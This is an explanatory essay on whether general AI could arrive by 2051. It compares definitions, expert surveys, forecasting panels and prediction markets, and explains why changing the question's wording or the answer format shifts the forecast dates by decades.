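# Could general AI arrive within 25 years, and does society's readiness affect the date?

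## What would count as general AI arriving by 2051?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most kinds of work. Narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. The leading systems of 2026 fall between the two. A single model can write software, draft a contract and help with research mathematics, but it still needs supervision on long jobs and has little skill with physical objects. Some executives say general AI is already here, while many researchers put it decades away. Part of that disagreement is about facts, and part arises because people use the same term for different events.

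A 25-year window starting in December 2026 ends in December 2051. Whether general AI arrives by then depends a good deal on which of those events counts as its arrival.

### The definitions that forecasters use

Two of the most cited definitions come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning the time when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. They were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Others estimated the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions cover plumbing and surgery as well as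 accountancy. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two sound nearly equivalent.

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, runs two questions with much more concrete tests. The easier one, known as the "weakly general AI" question, is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It has four criteria:

- The system passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of a former chatbot contest's silver prize.
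- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common knowledge.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

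One unified system must do all four tasks, so a combination of four specialized programs would not count. None of the tasks is something people do for a living, and according to the question's text, the bar is somewhat lower than in other definitions.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). According to a copy with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, the first criterion is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also show competence across many fields of knowledge and meet a robotics threshold.

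The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments), uses a definition based on occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. A footnote on the same page instead requires the system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and it omits the cost limit. Strictly, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

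*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists rival definitions. One requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems across ten cognitive domains against the standard of a well-educated adult. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, which must be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by its capabilities.

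### One imagined system, tested against each definition

Suppose a company has built a system that does all office work as well as a top professional. Running it costs ten times the salary of the person it would replace. It cannot manipulate physical objects, and the company has not released it.

| Definition | Physical work counts? | Cost limit | Must be on sale? | Does the imagined system qualify? |
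|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than humans | No | No: hands and cost |
| FAOL | Yes | Cheaper than humans | No | No: hands and cost |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | None | No, but publicly described | Probably, once its maker describes it |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, in part | None | No, but publicly announced | No: hands |
| LEAP | No | Five times human labor | Yes | No: cost and release |
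| Sarma and colleagues | Unclear | None | No | Arguable |

In the LEAP row, the system fails the definition but would meet it if the company halved the system's running costs and opened it to customers, even if the system learned nothing new. A price cut would not make it meet HLMI or FAOL, because it still could not fix a boiler. Price does not matter under the easier Metaculus question. The verdict there is only "probably" because skill at office work does not guarantee skill at an old Atari game, and a model trained on much of the internet may have seen more than ten SAT exams.

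Sarma and colleagues' definition gives no clear answer, because the answer depends on whether office work amounts to "most economically valuable work". They acknowledge that the phrase does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". The everyday sense of AGI is vague in the same way. Someone who thinks mainly of lawyers, programmers and analysts would call the imagined system general AI, but someone who thinks of nurses, builders and drivers would not.

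### Capability, deployment and transformation

The imagined system also shows how a technology can exist before outsiders notice it. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of general AI into three stages. Capability begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment begins when widely used products and workflows include that ability. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable on a large scale.

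Computer scientists mostly forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right. A system that first worked in a laboratory in 2049 would count as general AI arriving by 2051 if the test is capability, but the economy might have changed little by then.

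HLMI and FAOL both belong to the capability stage. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but this looks like a mistake, because AI Impacts asked when machines "could be built" to do every occupation, and that could be true while every human worker still had their job. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which the researchers then checked and revised. Both Metaculus questions concern publicly known capability. LEAP's definition falls between capability and deployment, since a product can be on sale for years before many firms rely on it.

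Capability is the earliest stage and the hardest to observe. Controlled tests measure performance on narrow tasks, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory evaluation can establish the broad, real-world abilities that matter most. A developer may also withhold a system. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, it limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Those abilities existed before the public could use them, and a dangerous ability can do harm without wide deployment.

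### How to read a probability by a date

A forecast of general AI pairs a probability with a date. AI Impacts asked for forecasts in two ways. Half of its respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a probability curve that starts near zero and rises with time. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%.

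A forecast's median is the date by which it gives a 50% chance of arrival, though readers can easily mistake it for a prediction that arrival will happen in that year. In August 2025, the harder Metaculus question had a median of July 2032. The same forecast gave a one-in-four chance of arrival before the end of November 2027, a one-in-four chance of arrival after December 2041, and a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199. For a reader who cares about 2051, the probability of arrival by that year is more useful than the median, and in this forecast it is above 75%.

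Individual forecasts can be combined into a group forecast in more than one way. LEAP reports the median date. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one respondent is sure of 2035 and another is sure of 2090, their average curve stays at 50% for the 55 years in between, although neither thinks arrival in those years is possible. A 50% figure for a group can therefore come from people who are all unsure or from two confident camps.

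Many forecasts are also conditional. HLMI respondents had to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so their dates don't account for a war or collapse that halts research. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its experts for the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the date if that happens, and the median answer was 2050. Treating that date as a 50% chance by 2050 and multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance overall, so saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate their forecast. The 40% figure is approximate because the two medians need not come from the same people.

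Whether a median forecast falls just before or just after 2051 doesn't matter very much. The LEAP experts' conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, less than two percentage points a year. Pushing the whole curve back by three years would move its median to 2053 but lower the chance of arrival by 2051 by only about five points.

### The claims that general AI is already here

Several prominent people said in 2026 that general AI already exists, which would make forecasts of its arrival moot. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, after Fridman proposed testing whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value forever. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers would accept that test.

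The larger dispute began with Astra's launch on September 3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term once had legal weight for OpenAI as a trigger in an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Brockman said it no longer did, and Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term. On September 6, Huang posted that AGI had arrived.

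Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded within hours by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The question was fair because Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, though an incentive does not make a claim false. Marcus's better point was that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reached much the same view of both men's statements and added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

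The most impressive evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the same simple software used to run every company's models. With software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, Astra's result is real progress, but the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite endings.

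Marcus's own criteria can be criticized too. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The complaint has some force, and according to the bet's text, the criteria come partly from an essay about matching leading humans.

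Later claims have followed the same pattern. On November 22, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts. The two statements hardly conflict, because a machine could prove a famous theorem and be unable to drive. On December 1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports this as a prediction, and Altman attached no test to it.

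In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his site One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick sets a standard before giving his verdict. He asks whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answers "almost". He concedes that this standard leaves out most actual jobs. Fable found a research question, gathered the data and wrote a paper that he rated above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. This took less than an hour of his time. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything.

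Much of the disagreement therefore goes away once each speaker names a definition. No one has shown that any system meets HLMI or FAOL, and LeCun's point about driving is enough to rule both out. But a model that learns strange games faster than most people plausibly meets much of the list in the easier Metaculus question. Whether any current system meets LEAP's definition is a real question of fact. OpenAI's own results for Astra, as the AGI Society lists them, include 41.4% on a test of automating work and 59.3% on a broad exam for AI agents. These scores don't measure how much of a job Astra can do, but they are hard to reconcile with beating a 90th-percentile professional on nine-tenths of the tasks in every office occupation. Even a shared definition would not end the disagreement about dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, experts who share a background, an employer and a set of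 evidence still often disagree widely about when general AI will come.

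## When do experts and forecasters expect general AI?

Experts and forecasters give dates for general AI that range from "already here" to the end of this century. The dates differ partly because people define general AI differently, and they also depend on who answered and when. Researchers have revised their forecasts quickly, and some of the most cited answers are now two or three years old.

### How AI researchers' dates have moved

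AI Impacts, which wrote the HLMI and FAOL questions, has surveyed AI researchers four times. According to its *FAQ* on methods, it has kept the questions almost identical throughout. It writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI venues, which were two conferences until 2022 and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
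|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three rounds. The dates for the fourth come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, which reported on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* after its publication in September 2026. Not everyone in a round answers every question. In 2023, AI Impacts put the HLMI question to one random group, which gave 1,714 usable answers, and the FAOL question to another, which gave 774.

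The forecast time to HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in December 2024. Eight years of that drop are the time that passed between the two surveys. The other 19 come from the forecast date moving earlier, almost entirely after 2022. The date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in little more than one, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The jump doesn't seem to be a result of AI Impacts widening its pool of researchers at the same time, because researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the two original ones. The shift was also too large to put down to chance.

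AI Impacts published the 2024 answers 21 months after collecting them. The respondents had not seen GPT-5, Astra or any other model released in 2025 or 2026. A repeat of the survey today might well give an earlier date, but past rounds are a poor guide to how much earlier, because the size of the revisions has varied widely.

It is also unclear what changed researchers' minds in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. The expected dates moved by only one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023. Most of the narrower tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. Even so, researchers seem to have revised their view of how far those tasks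 are from full human ability much more than their view of the tasks themselves.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date less directly. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same average speed. For example, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. The median was 19 years, or 2042 if counted from 2023. That date may be too late, because 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, while only 17% said the first half. But each answer concerned one area, and HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

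The average forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but individual researchers disagreed widely. Surveying 2,778 people let AI Impacts measure average opinion more precisely than before, though Grace and colleagues point out that the researchers had come no closer to agreeing with one another.

The FAOL dates have moved less steadily, shifting 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 66 years earlier by 2024. They have always fallen more than fifty years after the HLMI dates, and nobody has fully explained the gap. They also depend on which statistic is used. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, the median respondent gave FAOL a 50% chance within 100 years, or by 2116. The average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50% in 2136. Adamczewski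 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that turning the raw answers into a single curve requires several judgment calls, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

This survey series supports opposite answers for the 25-year window, depending on whether the milestone is HLMI or FAOL. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 implies a better than even chance by 2051, while a 50% chance of FAOL by 2098 implies a worse than even chance by 2051, and probably much worse. In the 2023 round, the chance of FAOL was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between them gives about 17% by 2051.

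### What the LEAP panel expects by 2051

LEAP's experts answered about 16 months after AI Impacts' latest respondents and considered only non-physical work. They also come from a wider range of professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the project, lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among them, and the Forecasting Research Institute also lists policy researchers and industry leaders. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

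The eighth round of questions, Wave 8, ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In it, experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The conditional chance rises by about 1.7 points a year between 2050 and 2065, so it reaches 51.7% by the end of 2051, which gives an overall chance of about 41%. If the superforecasters' curve rises at the same rate after 2047, their chance by the end of 2051 is about 45%.

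Multiplying medians in this way is only illustrative, as a panel of three people shows. Suppose they put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, so that the median is 80%. Suppose also that their chances of arrival by 2050, if AGI comes at all, are 90%, 50% and 20%, so that the median is 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%. The median of their actual forecasts depends on which person gave which answers:

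| | First person | Second person | Third person | Median overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who think AGI likelier also expect it sooner | 95% × 90% = 86% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 30% × 20% = 6% | 40% |
| Answers paired differently | 95% × 90% = 86% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 16% |

The top row is probably closer to the truth, because someone who thinks AGI is likely this century will usually expect it fairly soon. If so, 41% is a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

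The wording of the question causes a separate problem, because panelists forecast what their colleagues will say. A panelist who is sure that AGI will exist by 2045 might expect the others to resist the label until 2050, and would answer 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with a similar question, which asked experts what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 best matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It restored the original wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but for the probability that the panel will decide AGI exists. If the panel is slow to agree, 41% understates the chance that the technology will exist by 2051.

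Panelists' average rating of AI's future importance has also risen since the summer of 2025. In the first and eighth waves, the Institute asked where AI would stand in 2040 on writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer.

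In the later wave, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040. The conversion used above puts their estimated chance of AGI by then at about 22%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average, which a few very high answers can raise without moving the median. Still, they suggest that some panelists think AI could matter as much as farming did without outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation.

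Some of the panel's forecasts may already be out of date. The Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Most of the growth that experts expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks. This makes it more plausible that their AGI dates are too late, though one fast result on software tasks doesn't show that they are.

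### Forecasts for the 2030s and earlier

Metaculus users expect general AI considerably sooner. Their August 2025 forecast for the harder of the two questions has a median of July 2032. It gives a more than 75% chance of arrival by the end of 2051, at least 34 percentage points higher than the estimate for LEAP's experts. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues also found that prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power centered on the 2030s.

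The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. LEAP's standard covers every office occupation, while a system can meet the Metaculus criteria by passing a fixed set of tests, though one of those involves robotics. The two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve, but it is hard to tell how much without asking both the same question.

The most recent poll of researchers has the earliest dates. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, between October 1 and 9, 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results:

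- 22.3% thought AGI already existed.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% thought it could never exist.

Two-thirds of the respondents therefore thought that AGI had arrived or would arrive by 2031. This is the share of people who held that view, not the probability they gave it. Someone who picks "three to five years" is giving a best guess and may be quite unsure of it.

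Of the same respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% chose a date within five years or said that AGI was already here, at least 18% of the sample, or about 19 people, must belong to both groups. Unless they answered carelessly, those people expect the breakthrough very soon or believe it has already happened. Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought it would need a breakthrough, and Playtech reports that 12.7% put it more than 25 years away.

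The poll is recent, taken a month after the launch of Astra, but it is too small to be strong evidence on its own. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine points around a result of 66%, and people who agree to an online survey about AI are not a random sample of researchers. The poll's definition is also much easier to meet than HLMI, because it doesn't require the machine to do physical work or to be cheaper than a person. The poll therefore can't show that researchers' HLMI dates have moved from 2042 to 2031.

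The table below sets these forecasts side by side for the 25-year window. The LEAP figures are the estimates worked out above.

| Group | When they answered | Event | Implied chance by the end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | Above 50% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | Below 50% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 41% |
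| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 45% |
| Metaculus users | August 2025 | A public system meets the harder criteria | Above 75% |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained human on intellectual tasks | No probability given, but 66% say by 2031 or already |

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. When so few people reply, even a small difference between their views and those of the people who didn't reply can change the result. If the tenth who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, and the other nine-tenths would have said 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41%.

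AI Impacts has tried to keep such differences small. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI's dangers had no special reason to accept. It pays respondents, at one point $50 each, to attract people who would not answer out of interest. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. AI Impacts also argues that a response rate of 10% to 15% is normal for a mailing of this size. It is defending its own work, but the details are specific enough for critics to check.

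Some groups are still missing or over-represented:

- **Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia** were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited in 2023. They expected HLMI earlier than others, so a balanced sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.
- **Women** replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, which limits the possible error.
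- **AI safety researchers** are probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts estimates that they can't be a large share, because only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- **Staff of the leading AI companies** are probably under-represented, as Portfolio notes, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names.

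Staff at AI companies are the survey's most important omission for forecasting dates. They use new models months before anyone else and know which experiments have failed, so they have information that the average conference author lacks. They also have more reason to believe in fast progress, since they chose to work on it and often own shares in their employers. Including them would probably make the survey's date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

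Academic researchers have their own interests, since their funding and standing benefit when people think their field is important, but a date of 2040 serves those interests about as well as 2060. A more serious weakness, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. AI Impacts also advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

LEAP's superforecasters have shown that they can forecast, but many know less about AI than the researchers do. The Forecasting Research Institute checks panelists' predictions against events, which gives them a reason to be careful about 2026 or 2030. These checks have little effect on forecasts for 2050, which no one can score for decades. The Institute also invites experts for their professional standing, so its median depends on its ratio of economists to computer scientists. Metaculus users choose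 their own questions, and those who forecast AGI are likely to follow AI closely and take the idea seriously.

The heads of the AI companies have the largest financial stake and give some of the earliest dates. According to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than they do. Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Altman praised its next models, but neither gave a probability or a test that could prove him wrong. Both men run a company that needs investors to believe in large future profits, so their optimism about dates would be unsurprising whatever the facts were.

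Some of their other statements are harder to explain as salesmanship. In September 2026, Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing OpenAI's pace, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for slower development and outside evaluation of models. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports both statements and adds that the leader of an Anthropic safety team put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Anyone who believes that must also think there is at least a 10% chance of extremely capable AI by the mid-2030s. A company that slows down gives up revenue, so these remarks are better evidence of sincere belief than a product launch is. They are still weak evidence of when general AI will arrive, partly because a slowdown that bound every company could protect the current leaders.

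Employees can also be sincere but mistaken, and some warn listeners about their own financial interest. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the dangers of superintelligence. It found them mainly through its own contacts and says they are not representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

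## Why does rewording the question move the answer by decades?

AI researchers' forecasts imply that machines will be able to do every task decades before they can do every job, even though jobs are made up of tasks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations, was 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks. In the 2024 round the gap was 56 years. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, originally meant "task" so broadly that any occupation would count as one complicated task, according to *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a former AI Impacts employee. On that reading, HLMI should arrive at about the same time as FAOL or a little later.

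Because AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, something about the questions themselves must produce the gap.

### Why jobs seem harder than tasks

The FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, estimated a date for it, and finally gave a date for FAOL. The HLMI group had instead considered a few narrower tasks from a list of 39. Researchers thought all but six of the 39 had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

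Someone who has just named the hardest job to automate can't consistently date full automation of labor (FAOL) earlier than that job, while someone who has just thought about folding laundry gets no such reminder of the hard cases. If these earlier steps explain the gap between the two forecasts, FAOL may be the more carefully considered one, since it depends on the last occupation to be automated. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to neglect hard cases. Respondents put a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics 27 years away, three years after HLMI, even though HLMI is supposed to cover every task. However, the two figures come mostly from different people, and the problem might be beyond humans as well.

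The LessWrong post suggests checking whether people who happened to get harder tasks gave later HLMI dates. It also suggests asking the same people both questions, which would be a more direct test.

Another possibility is that respondents understood "task" and "occupation" differently. In the preprint of their 2023 results, Grace and colleagues suggested that people may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations. Their data count against this. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics, 77 under the sciences, 56 under healthcare practitioners and 49 under management. Healthcare includes some physical work, such as surgery, but few respondents seem to have been thinking of manual trades such as plumbing.

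The same answers better fit the idea that tasks are narrow and well specified, while jobs include vague responsibilities such as deciding which research is worth doing. The post's author tentatively favors this kind of explanation. Researchers may also know best what makes their own work difficult.

Some respondents may have given the date by which they expect machines to take over every job, although both questions ruled this out. The name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) makes the mistake easy. *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a business news article from PYMNTS, took the 2116 date as a sign of a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". If respondents read the question that way too, they were predicting that employers would keep people for more than half a century in jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply. The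 FAOL date would then be a forecast of deployment and only weak evidence of when respondents expect machines to be capable of every job.

The FAOL question left out the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science, so its respondents could allow for wars and other disasters. That can't explain much of the gap. The averaged 2023 curves give HLMI a slightly better than even chance by 2051 and FAOL about 20%. Disruption alone would account for the difference only if respondents saw roughly a 60% chance of a catastrophe that stops AI research before 2051. According to the LessWrong post, most people also probably don't read the wording closely enough to notice the missing assumption.

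A commenter under the post suggests that respondents may put the automation of every occupation far in the future because they don't want to contemplate machines running companies and governments. But the same reluctance should have pushed back their HLMI dates, since "every task" also includes running a government.

Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the same about the 2024 round. The steps and the narrow reading of "task" seem the best explanations, and both could contribute, because each would lead the HLMI group to picture easier work. If so, FAOL is closer to what most people mean by general AI, and the researchers are less optimistic than the HLMI date suggests.

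### One belief, two answer formats

The survey's two answer formats also give different results for the same definition. An invented respondent, Ana, might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 30, 65% within 40 and 90% within 70.

In the fixed-probabilities format, Ana sees the figures 10%, 50% and 90% and fills in 10, 30 and 70 years. In the fixed-years format, she sees 10, 20 and 40 years and fills in 10%, 30% and 65%. All her answers lie on the same curve, so either format would show that she expects an even chance after 30 years.

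Real respondents are not like Ana. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040. The fixed-years group needed 34 years, or until 2057. AI Impacts had assigned the formats at random, and it had found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The median raw answers, which Adamczewski lists in his reanalysis of the 2023 survey, show the conflict before any curve-fitting:

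| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until each chance | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20, 90% after 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70, 90% after 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The typical researcher says 20 years when asked how soon HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, but says 30% when asked how likely it is to arrive within 20 years.

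The effect also appears for a single familiar job, so the vagueness of "every task" doesn't explain it. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the other format, about 85% of respondents dated that 50% chance to 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

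In the 2023 round, the fixed-years format gave a date for an even chance of HLMI that fell after the 25-year window closes at the end of 2051, while the other format gave one well before then. If both dates moved five years earlier in the 2024 round, as the combined date did, the fixed-years date would now be about 2052, just outside the window. The better than even chance of HLMI by 2051 therefore depends partly on how AI Impacts combines the formats.

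### From three answers per person to one curve

AI Impacts turns each person's three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable parameters. Two parameters can match any two of the points, but usually not all three. When the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two points well and miss the third. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

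Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points. These curves are his own proprietary work, so he had some reason to want them to change the combined result. He found that they barely do, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Every such curve assumes that the milestone is certain to happen eventually, though nobody stated this. The fixed-years format also stops at 50 years, or 2073 for the 2023 round, so the evidence for any later FAOL date is partly extrapolation from a formula.

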